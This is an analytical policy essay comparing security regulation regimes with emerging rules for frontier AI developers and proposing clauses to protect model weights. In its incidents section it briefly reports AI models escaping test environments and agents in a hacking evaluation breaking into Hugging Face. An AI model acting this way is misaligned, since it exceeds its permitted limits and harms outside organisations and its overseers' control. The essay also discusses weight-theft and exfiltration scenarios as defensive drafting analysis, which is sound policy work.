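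The first result is stronger than the second because the researchers planted the flaws and knew what a scanner should have found. It covers only one part of the regime, the automated outside scan, and a full on-site assessment may do better. Scanning is probably lenient because the merchant chooses and pays the scanning company, which may lose customers if it fails too many of them. Independent verification therefore needs someone to test the verifiers, and planting known flaws is an inexpensive way to do it. A regulator could use the same method on any firm that audits frontier developers.

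### Two rules that gained named measures

Defence contractors and merchants have had detailed requirements from early on. Comparing one group of organisations before and after its rule became specific would be more informative, and two regimes have recently made their rules specific.

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses other than banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. When it took effect in 2003, it required each of them to have a security programme suited to its size and the sensitivity of its data, much as the Security Rule does. The FTC rewrote it in 2021, and the main new duties applied from June 2023. Firms must now encrypt customer data, use multi-factor authentication, keep an inventory of their systems, and either monitor them continuously or run yearly penetration tests and six-monthly vulnerability scans. Firms with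 data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the duties, including the tests.

New York State's hospital rule, adopted in October 2024, requires specific security measures in addition to HIPAA's requirements. Hospitals must appoint a chief information security officer, test their defences every year, and require multi-factor authentication for anyone who connects to the internal network from outside. They had a year to comply with most of the rule, but the requirement to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours took effect immediately.

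Both rules let a security officer approve an alternative to multi-factor authentication in writing. This resembles HIPAA's addressable category, since the person who decides works for the regulated organisation. But multi-factor authentication applies by default under both rules, and a named person is responsible for any exception, whereas under the Security Rule an organisation can leave it out without anyone having decided to.

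It is too early to say whether either change reduced breaches. The FTC also has no figures from before the new measures became compulsory, because it began collecting breach reports 11 months later, in May 2024. State breach notices go back further and might supply those figures.

New York offers a better comparison, because hospitals across the border in New Jersey and Pennsylvania are subject only to HIPAA. But the numbers are small. New York has roughly 200 general hospitals, and about 2% of US hospitals had a publicised breach in 2013. Even at three times that rate, New York would have about 12 breaches a year, and a fall to eight could easily be chance. Counting the hospitals whose login pages require a second proof of identity would give an answer much sooner than waiting for breaches.

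### Chemical plants and the electric grid

The chemical programme kept its requirements flexible, but the government checked how each plant met them. Mitch and colleagues report that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a regulated site, which is why the government did not rely on the owners' judgement. Each high-risk plant assessed its own vulnerabilities and wrote a plan explaining how its measures would meet the 18 outcome-based standards. Officials reviewed the plan, approved it or sent it back, and inspected the site. Coglianese and Lazer said management-based regulation needs this kind of examination, which HIPAA mostly lacks.

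In 2013 congressional auditors estimated that the government would need seven to nine years to review a backlog of about 3,120 plans. Congress created a faster route for lower-risk sites the next year.

Flexible wording alone also did not keep the programme up to date. The standards required plants to secure their cyber systems, a goal that does not go out of date, but plants and reviewers relied on guidance from 2009 to decide what was good enough. A 2020 review found that the government had not reviewed or updated this guidance in more than a decade, and some plants said the standards were no longer relevant to them. This suggests that flexible rules adapt to new technology only if someone maintains the guidance, just as someone must update a prescriptive list.

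The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. There is no good measure of what it achieved, because attacks on chemical plants were too rare to show an effect.

The electric grid went from voluntary standards to mandatory ones. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up its own body to write reliability standards. Some utilities did not fully follow the standards, and the body had no authority to enforce them. It asked Congress for that authority and received it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Federal regulators now approve and enforce its standards, which bind the companies that run the main power network.

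The industry still writes the grid's cybersecurity standards, and a 2019 federal review found that they did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. A utility could therefore comply with every line and still lack some of those practices. Companies that write their own prescriptive rules can keep out demanding measures as easily as a clinic can leave encryption out of its plan.

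### RAND's comparison

Mitch and colleagues examined these regimes together with HIPAA, nuclear power regulation and the rules for classified information and government cloud services. They do not name a winner. This is their summary of the trade-offs, slightly reworded:

| Type of requirement | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Consistent across organisations; clear enough to enforce; easier to understand and adopt | Rigid; can encourage box-ticking instead of a security strategy |
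| Flexible (risk-informed or outcome-based) | Suits varied organisations; allows for new threats and methods; encourages a security mindset | Leaves room to underinvest; costly to oversee and hard to scale; burdensome for small organisations |

The evidence supports some of these entries better than others. The backlog of chemical plans and OCR's small audit programme both fit the claim that flexible rules are costly to oversee. But prescriptive rules were also costly to verify, which was one reason the defence certification stopped. The burden on small organisations is not clearly an argument against flexibility, since small contractors objected just as strongly to a fixed list of 110 requirements. The entry "Encourages a security mindset" rests mostly on the opinions of people the researchers interviewed. OCR's auditors found little sign of such a mindset at clinics that had bought a policy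 manual and never adapted it.

Their firmest conclusion is that without audits or other independent verification, companies are less likely to comply fully, and even well-intentioned ones may fall short. Their main evidence is HIPAA's audits and the 2019 defence audit, which both found widespread failures after years of self-assessment. HIPAA's requirements were flexible and the defence requirements were prescriptive, which is good evidence that wording was not the main cause. Neither case shows how much compliance improves once outsiders start checking regularly, because OCR has not sustained its audits and the defence department suspended its programme.

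Verification can also fail by being too slow. The government's approval scheme for cloud services could not keep up with the number of providers applying, and some federal agencies responded by using services it had not approved. Mitch and colleagues describe ways to use inspectors' time better. Nuclear regulators, for example, require plants to report performance indicators and security events, and they inspect plants with repeated or serious problems more often.

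Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security because they had limited public data on how secure the regulated organisations were. Their comparison mainly concerns compliance, and a company can comply with a weak rule. Regulators could collect this kind of data. Defence contractors already have to report security incidents to the department, and 126 of them reported 248 between March 2015 and June 2018. If outside assessments had gone ahead, the department could have compared later incidents at contractors that passed with those at contractors still waiting to be assessed.

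## What AI developers are now required or have promised to do

HIPAA and the payment card standard differ in whether the text names security measures and whether anyone outside the company checks them. The rules for frontier developers can be compared in the same way. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a detailed code that companies can sign, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. All four let the developer decide which attackers its model weights should be safe from, though the EU code limits that choice far more than the others do.

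### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders.

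The law does not require any specific practice or result. A developer that described weak protection for its model weights and then followed that description would comply. HIPAA requires more, because a hospital's safeguards must be reasonable and appropriate.

SB 53 is stricter than HIPAA once a company has chosen its security measures. A hospital can keep its risk analysis in its own files, but a large developer must publish its framework, implement it and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance. The law therefore makes voluntary promises legally binding, although $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that just reaches the law's revenue threshold.

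A company can also weaken its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to be sound. The company may also redact the published text to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the full text for five years. Hiding the details of a security plan from thieves is reasonable, but it may leave the public with little to hold the company to.

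The word "unreleased" could cause trouble in court, where M.D. Anderson won its case on a smaller point of wording. The word most naturally means that the company has not published the weights, which would cover a model that customers use only over the internet. But elsewhere the law requires developers to state a model's "release date", so a company could argue that a model on sale has already been released and that the duty doesn't cover its weights.

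California's reporting duty leaves out most thefts of model weights. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but stolen weights count only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete copy of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under that definition unless someone was injured or killed. By contrast, a clinic that loses 500 unencrypted patient files has to report the loss even if there is no sign that anyone has misused them. The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts leading to property damage, but uses it only to decide which employees the law protects. The yearly incident figures that California will publish from 2027 will therefore be a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

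Under SB 53, a developer's framework must also cover its approach to "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could report that and comply. The Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but SB 53 does not assign any agency to inspect a developer's security.

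### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to HIPAA. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill the legislature passed for requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with the legislature on changes to bring the act into line with California's, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

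The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's wording on weights. The main difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them, which gives the state a way to reject a vague framework. New York also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so developers don't have to report a theft of weights that injures nobody. They must report incidents that meet the definition within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

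The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

New York has gone further than California on enforcement by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will oversee its law. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years and may not operate a frontier model in New York without one. They must also pay an assessment that funds the office. OCR has never had anything similar, and its audits stopped for lack of money.

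The office has broad power to write rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that it may demand further reporting or publication. It is less clear whether the office could order a developer to take a particular security measure, since the act regulates what companies disclose. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want the same role in AI.

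### The EU code and its replaceable measures

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers one way to show that they do. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

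A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, and it must reflect what the model can do. The company then implements the measures listed in an appendix, which include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every place that holds a copy, and defending against insiders. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

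The code allows a company to deviate from most of the listed measures, for example because of its "organisational context and digital infrastructure". As with HIPAA's addressable category, the company judges for itself whether a measure fits. But a company that deviates must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective, whereas a hospital needs an alternative under HIPAA only if one is reasonable. The code's examples of reasons to deviate do not include the cost of security.

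The larger difference is that an AI developer must send its justification to a regulator. A hospital that leaves out encryption writes down why and keeps the document for six years in case OCR asks for it. An AI developer must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office how its substitute meets the objective, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. It must also pass on any available reports from the independent security reviews that the code provides for, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office does not have to approve a substitute in advance, so the developer can release the model first and defend the substitute later.

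Under the code, developers don't have to secure a model if a more capable model has downloadable weights. Guarding weights does little good when anyone can download better ones, but the exemption also means that another company's release can suddenly end the duty.

The Security Goal is the weakest part of the code, which specifies the kinds of attacker the goal must include but not how skilled they are. "Insider threats" could mean a curious employee or an engineer working for a foreign government. Two signatories could set very different goals and both comply, with each measuring its safeguards against its own goal.

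The Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but it may not have enough staff to use these powers. The chairs who led the Code's drafting, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would be 7 to 20 staff per company, whereas OCR had one investigator for roughly every 20,000 regulated entities in 2023. The chairs also asked for a review about every two years, so that the list of measures would not go out of date as the Security Rule has.

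### The White House Accord and the unpublished framework

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. It also reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves.

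Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will run internal controls on its models, and a separate internal team will confirm that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and make sure the problems are fixed. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

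The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed some in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house model safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to convene the independent board committee |

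Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one in December, receive no results for two years and still have met every deadline.

The accord's main gap for this subject is that its controls concern what the models do. Companies agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop models from breaking into other people's systems. webindia123's detailed account does not mention model weights or thieves. An auditor could confirm that every control works without checking who can copy the model. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as merchants choose the firms that scan their online shops, so the auditors have the same reason to be lenient.

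In a second federal arrangement, a June 2026 executive order set up early government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The administration finished the voluntary framework for this access in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot assess it. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments, keep detailed access logs, and limit access even for the company's own employees. These are specific security measures, but they may apply only during the review.

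Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to what McGuire called "secret, voluntary rules". Other developers cannot learn from a secret rule what is good enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies it evenly.

The government also has more power over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market. According to Fortune, officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before it could offer them again. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The controls were a much heavier sanction than any HIPAA fine and worked within weeks, but they were not based on any published security standard that Anthropic had failed to meet.

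Defence procurement may eventually produce prescriptive security requirements for AI developers. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The act pointed the department towards existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), but the department has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

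### Two texts that went further

California nearly enacted a law that combined a flexible security duty with outside checks. *SB 1047* would have required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training a large model. HIPAA's Security Rule sorts its safeguards under the same three headings. Unlike HIPAA, the bill named the most capable attackers the protections had to take into account, "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". Advanced persistent threats are well-funded groups, often working for governments, that stay hidden in a network for months.

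The bill also tried to make compliance easier to prove. Each developer's safety and security protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. From 2026, an outside auditor with access to the unredacted documents would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. Violations that caused serious harm, including theft of property, could have brought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, a 10% penalty would be $10 million, ten times the most SB 53 allows for one violation.

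Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

The other text was a federal rule on exporting AI chips, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Foreign data centres that wanted standing permission to receive chips would have had to meet named federal security standards. The rule never bound anyone, because the department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, which it considered burdensome and bad for innovation and diplomacy.

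The table sorts all of these by the two questions.

| Rule or commitment | Does it name measures for protecting weights? | Does anyone outside the company check? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, the company describes its own | No inspections; the attorney general can sue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No, the company describes its own in detail | A dedicated office reviews reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
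| EU code | Yes, but the company may substitute equivalents | The AI Office receives reports; independent reviews | In force for signatories |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors, chosen by the company | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Federal testing framework | Not public | The government, for models companies submit | Voluntary |
| SB 1047 | No, "reasonable" protections | Yearly outside audit | Vetoed 2024 |
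| Chip-export rule | Yes, for some foreign data centres | Government licensing | Rescinded 2025 |

### RAND's five security levels

No American text in force sets a level of security that developers must reach. Security is usually measured against the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, which the EU code cites as an example of relevant guidance. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to attacking the supply chain, and defines each level by the kind of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

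| Level | Attackers it should stop | What such an attacker can roughly spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
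| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are outcome-based, because each one states what the company must withstand. To reach them, RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the software that uses the weights so that nobody can copy the weights through it. In 2024, RAND thought the fifth level was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

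An outcome stated this way is much clearer than "reasonable", but a company still cannot observe whether it has achieved that outcome. A developer that has never detected a theft may have reached level 4, or a state agency may have copied its model without leaving a trace. The closest substitute is to hire testers with a budget similar to the attackers' and see whether they get in. That is feasible for level 3, but few testers could imitate a thousand people working for years.

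### What the three leading developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that requires stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. When a model crosses a threshold in the policy, the company must have a stated set of protections in place. Each company wrote its own thresholds and decides for itself when a model has crossed one.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a standard called ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers attacks by criminal gangs and corporate spies, as well as broad, untargeted state hacking, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. That puts ASL-3 near RAND's third security level.

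OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires tighter security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology, hacking or improving AI itself. It describes types of control, such as layered defences and strict access management, and calls for third-party auditors to validate them regularly. It does not tie these controls to a RAND security level, so it is hard to tell which attackers the company is promising to stop.

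Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Using a public scale makes the promise easy to compare. But the framework presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field, and adds that they would protect society only if other developers matched them.

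The security levels look low given the stated dangers. A company at level 2 could probably stop a hacker with $10,000, but not a criminal syndicate with $1 million. Google DeepMind argues that stolen weights are only one way the harm could happen, and that very tight security slows research and is expensive to maintain. But a criminal group that wanted such a model would still be better equipped than the attacker the company planned for.

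### How the promises have held up

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for them, but it could no longer rule this out. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. The limits are clever because weights are so large that copying them out would take a thief a long time. No law required either control. Hospitals under HIPAA have often adopted well-known safeguards only after a breach, so Anthropic's decision is evidence that a developer with expertise and a flexible policy can act earlier.

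Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had changed the standard. Under the new version, ASL-3 covered "basic" insiders, meaning employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have that access or can request it, and insiders compromised by a state. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

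There is a case for excluding some employees from the threats Anthropic's standard covers. Engineers cannot run a model without access to the systems that hold it, and stopping a determined engineer from stealing it is far harder than keeping out everyone else. A company that admits it cannot do this yet is more honest than one that claims to be safe from all insiders. But because of the timing, a regulator could not have told from the result alone whether Anthropic had met its standard or changed the standard to match the security it already had. The excluded employees are also the people best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's third security level includes protection against insiders.

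SB 53, which came into force the following January, would not have prevented the revision. It would only have improved openness, by requiring Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days. The EU code might do more, because a signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders, but Anthropic could argue that employees without access are insiders too.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It dropped its pledge to stop training stronger models if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance. It argued that competitors were pressing ahead, governments had not acted, and pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in the lead. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without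 comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk does not rise much.

These reasons are about competition, and they are sincere enough to take seriously. A company that spends two years hardening its systems may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every developer, whether flexible or prescriptive, removes that excuse. HIPAA at least had that advantage, because a hospital could not drop its duties just because a competing hospital ignored them.

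### Incidents and the California lawsuit

Most of the security incidents that developers have confirmed since 2025 did not involve model weights. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some business customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. Contractors have posed a similar problem under HIPAA, because weak security at any company that holds the data puts them at risk.

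In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, models broke out. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their limits. The accord's promise to stop models from hacking followed these disclosures, much as the FTC writes specific measures into its orders after a failure.

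A model escaping a test environment differs from someone stealing a model, but both breach a boundary the company believed was secure. These escapes are known because the companies disclosed them. If a copy of the weights had left by the same route, SB 53 would not have required the companies to report it unless someone was hurt.

In the most serious case, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

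The suit will test how a court interprets that word. OpenAI can argue that it had a mechanism for isolating the agents but that it failed, much as M.D. Anderson argued about encryption. California will probably need Daniel Solove's broader test, which asks whether the safeguards were reasonably effective. The Wyndham ruling helps the state because it did not depend on a rule naming the missing measure, but Wyndham's failures were gross. If OpenAI can show that it took serious precautions, the case may come down to a disagreement between experts over how much isolation is enough, the kind of dispute that worried the judges in LabMD. A settlement would avoid that dispute but would not clarify what the law expects of other developers.

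## Drafting security requirements for AI developers and model weights

Following the attack on Hugging Face, California has asked a court to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. A legislature can settle more of that question in advance, and the history of health data enforcement shows which wordings to avoid. Its usefulness beyond that depends on how closely frontier developers resemble hospitals.

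### How far the comparison with health care holds

The Security Rule covers more than a million organisations, while a rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps ten. This weakens Kaplow's cost argument for naming specific measures, because if ten developers each spent $1 million interpreting a vague duty, the total would be only $10 million. The finding that a regulator cannot inspect everyone would also not apply to so few developers, and Mitch and colleagues expect the small number to allow more direct and tailored oversight.

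Frontier developers can judge their own risks far better than a four-doctor clinic can, which favours flexible requirements. But OCR's case against Anthem showed that in health care, expertise did not guarantee attention to risk. Competition may make this problem worse for AI. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to security, driven by a desire not to slow down.

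Nobody can take back stolen patient records or stolen weights, but a stolen model loses its value faster. RAND reports that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a rival could match a stolen model after two years with an eighth of the original computing power. A penalty that took five years, as OSF's settlement did, would come when the stolen model was already obsolete. The case against relying on enforcement after a breach is therefore even stronger for AI than for health data.

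Thefts of model weights may also go unnoticed, which weakens one of the more encouraging lessons from health care. The exemption for encrypted data gave hospitals a reason to encrypt because they wanted to avoid announcing a loss, but a developer that never notices a theft would not announce it anyway. Regulators therefore cannot rely on incident reports to learn whether a developer's defences work, and will need to test them.

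Some attackers are states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that frontier developers were not protected against a state that made them a priority target. A short list of basic measures might have kept the intruder out of Change Healthcare's portal, but it would not stop a state that assigned a hundred skilled people to an attack for a year. Basic measures still matter, because a state agency will use a stolen password if one works.

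Attack methods change within months, which strengthens the case against fixed lists of security requirements. But flexible wording is still a problem, because hospitals that could choose whether to adopt multi-factor authentication often did so only after a breach.

Model weights are easier to protect than patient records in one respect, because a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while thousands of staff need a hospital's records. This makes it more practical to require specific measures for weights, since the same measures suit most developers.

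### Access to the weights

A legislature could write a duty to control access to weights in three ways:

- Reasonable safeguards: "The developer shall maintain reasonable safeguards against unauthorised access to model weights."
- Named measure: "The developer shall implement a mechanism that requires two people to approve access to model weights."
- Outcome: "No unauthorised person shall gain access to model weights."

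Each draft is open to at least one of the failures that earlier regimes ran into.

| Earlier failure | Reasonable safeguards | Named measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.D. Anderson's "mechanism" argument | A partial effort may count as reasonable | Protecting one copy may be enough | Any intrusion is a violation |
| LabMD's unenforceable order | Experts disagree about what is reasonable | A court can check for the measure | A court can act only if someone detects the intrusion |
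| Risk analysis copied from a template | A bought policy manual can pass for a safeguard | An inspector can look for the measure itself | Paperwork does not help, but only a test would reveal that |
| Outdated list | The wording does not age | The wording ages if it names a technology | The wording does not age |

The named measure is the easiest to fix. It could read, "Nobody may read or copy any part of any copy of the weights unless two authorised people have approved that request." One unapproved copy would then be a violation. The clause would also need an exception for the software that answers customers, because that software reads the weights all day and the company could not operate if every read needed approval. The exception could allow software to load the weights only after two authorised people have approved that version of it.

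Nobody can tell whether a developer is meeting the outcome draft, and it would punish a careful company even if a state had used a thousand people to attack it. A better version describes something an inspector can test: "An attacker who controls one employee's account and computer shall be unable to read the weights." The inspector can give a tester an ordinary employee's login and check whether the tester can read the weights. The criminals who broke into Change Healthcare started with roughly that level of access.

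Rewording does little to make the draft requirement for reasonable safeguards clearer. SB 1047 named the most capable attackers that protections had to take into account, but two experts could still have disagreed about how much protection was enough. The reasonable-safeguards clause is useful as a backstop because it covers measures that nobody thought to list, and the Wyndham case suggests that courts can apply such wording to gross neglect.

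### Limits on copying the weights out

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out of the building, and a limit on outgoing data slows the copying down. If *S* is the size of the weights and *r* is the fastest rate at which the thief can send data out, the theft takes

*T* = *S* / *r*.

Suppose a developer's best model fills 2 terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. At 2 megabits per second, it would take about 93 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

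A clause requiring "reasonable limits" on outgoing data would probably produce a dispute between experts, because the developer could argue that customers need a fast connection. A limit of 2 megabits per second would be clear but unworkable. A service that sends customers 1 terabyte of text a day needs more than 40 times that rate. A higher fixed limit would soon be wrong too, because models and customer traffic both grow.

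The better draft sets a minimum time for a theft and lets the developer decide how to limit transfer speeds: "A thief inside these systems shall need at least 100 days to send out a usable copy of the weights by any route, and the developer shall detect the attempt before a tenth of the copy has left." Developers and inspectors can check this with arithmetic. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the imaginary developer's customer traffic would move 10 gigabytes a day and need 200 days to copy the weights. But weights can be compressed with some loss of quality, and a copy compressed to a quarter of its size would take only 50 days, so the developer would fail the requirement and have to tighten its controls.

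The words "by any route" rule out the kind of narrow analysis that clinics produced for the electronic records payments, which covered one system and ignored the rest. They cover backups, maintenance connections and portable drives, which can hold 2 terabytes and fit in a pocket. For portable drives, it is simpler to name a specific measure, a ban on removable storage in rooms that hold the weights. Testers can check the other routes by planting a decoy file the same size as the weights and trying to send it out.

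### Insiders

*Security* also describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Employees like that already have access. A clause requiring "reasonable measures against insider threats" would let the developer decide who counts as an insider, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard.

Specific measures suit this duty well because the basic precautions are old and change slowly. A clause could require the developer to run background checks on everyone with access to the systems that hold the weights, end that access within one hour of a person leaving the company, and keep logs that the people they cover cannot alter. Each requirement is definite enough for a court to enforce, and the Memorial case showed what can happen when a former employee's login still works.

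A private background check can find a conviction, but it is unlikely to reveal that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's vetting programmes.

The matching outcome could read: "No single person, whatever their position, shall be able to copy the weights without another person learning of it before the copy leaves." This wording covers the head of security as well as a new engineer. A regulator could test compliance by giving a tester real administrator rights for a few weeks. The requirement would not stop two employees who collude. Requiring three people to approve each request would make collusion harder, but it would also slow the engineers who work with the weights every day. A regulator would have to decide how much delay the extra protection is worth.

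### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic's 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers "test their own defenses regularly". If this wording became law, a company could run one cursory scan a year and report success. Requiring a specific test would not be enough to prevent this, since HHS assumed that its proposed yearly penetration test would take an average of three hours.

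The clause therefore has to state how large the test is and who picks the testers: "Once a year, a team assigned by the regulator shall spend at least 40 person-months attacking the developer's systems and shall send its report to the regulator and the developer on the same day." Forty person-months is ten people working for four months, close to the effort of the attacker in RAND's third security level. If the regulator assigns the team, the developer can't choose a lenient one, and planted flaws like those in BuggyCart would expose careless teams.

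An outcome clause might say that a team of testers "shall fail to obtain the decoy weights". If every successful attack brought a fine, developers would have good reason to restrict what testers could try. A better rule would fine a company for leaving a flaw open after a deadline, rather than for having the flaw.

Even a clean result is weak evidence of security. If a capable team has a 20% chance of getting in on each attempt, the developer will pass its first test 80% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 20%, a regulator would need 14 failed attacks in a row, because 0.8 to the fourteenth power is about 0.04. At one test a year, that would take 14 years, and the systems would have changed completely by then. Attack tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they cannot replace the named measures because they are poor at certifying security.

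### A rule that combines them

No single type of wording works best for all four duties. Named measures work for access and insiders, an outcome works for copying, and testing needs a named minimum effort with a deadline for repairs. A combined rule would have five parts:

- a security floor of about ten named measures, worded to cover every copy, person and login
- outcome goals above the floor, which become stricter as models become more dangerous
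- a security plan that an outside body approves before the developer trains or uses a model that triggers a stricter goal
- a fixed date every six months by which the regulator must confirm or change each named measure
- substitutes for a named measure only with the regulator's written approval in advance

The approved plan is the most important part of this approach. With only a general outcome goal, a court has to decide what the goal means after something has gone wrong. Once a regulator has approved one developer's plan for meeting the goal, the plan works like a rule written for that company. An inspector can compare the developer's systems with it, and a judge would not need rival experts to decide whether the developer had followed it. Reviewers would also see a copied template as soon as a developer submitted it, whereas OCR usually sees a clinic's risk analysis only after a breach.

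Approval can become a bottleneck, as it did in the chemical programme, but reviewers there had thousands of plans to read. An agency with ten plans to review could accept a legal deadline of 60 days. Developers could keep using their existing models under the old plan while they waited.

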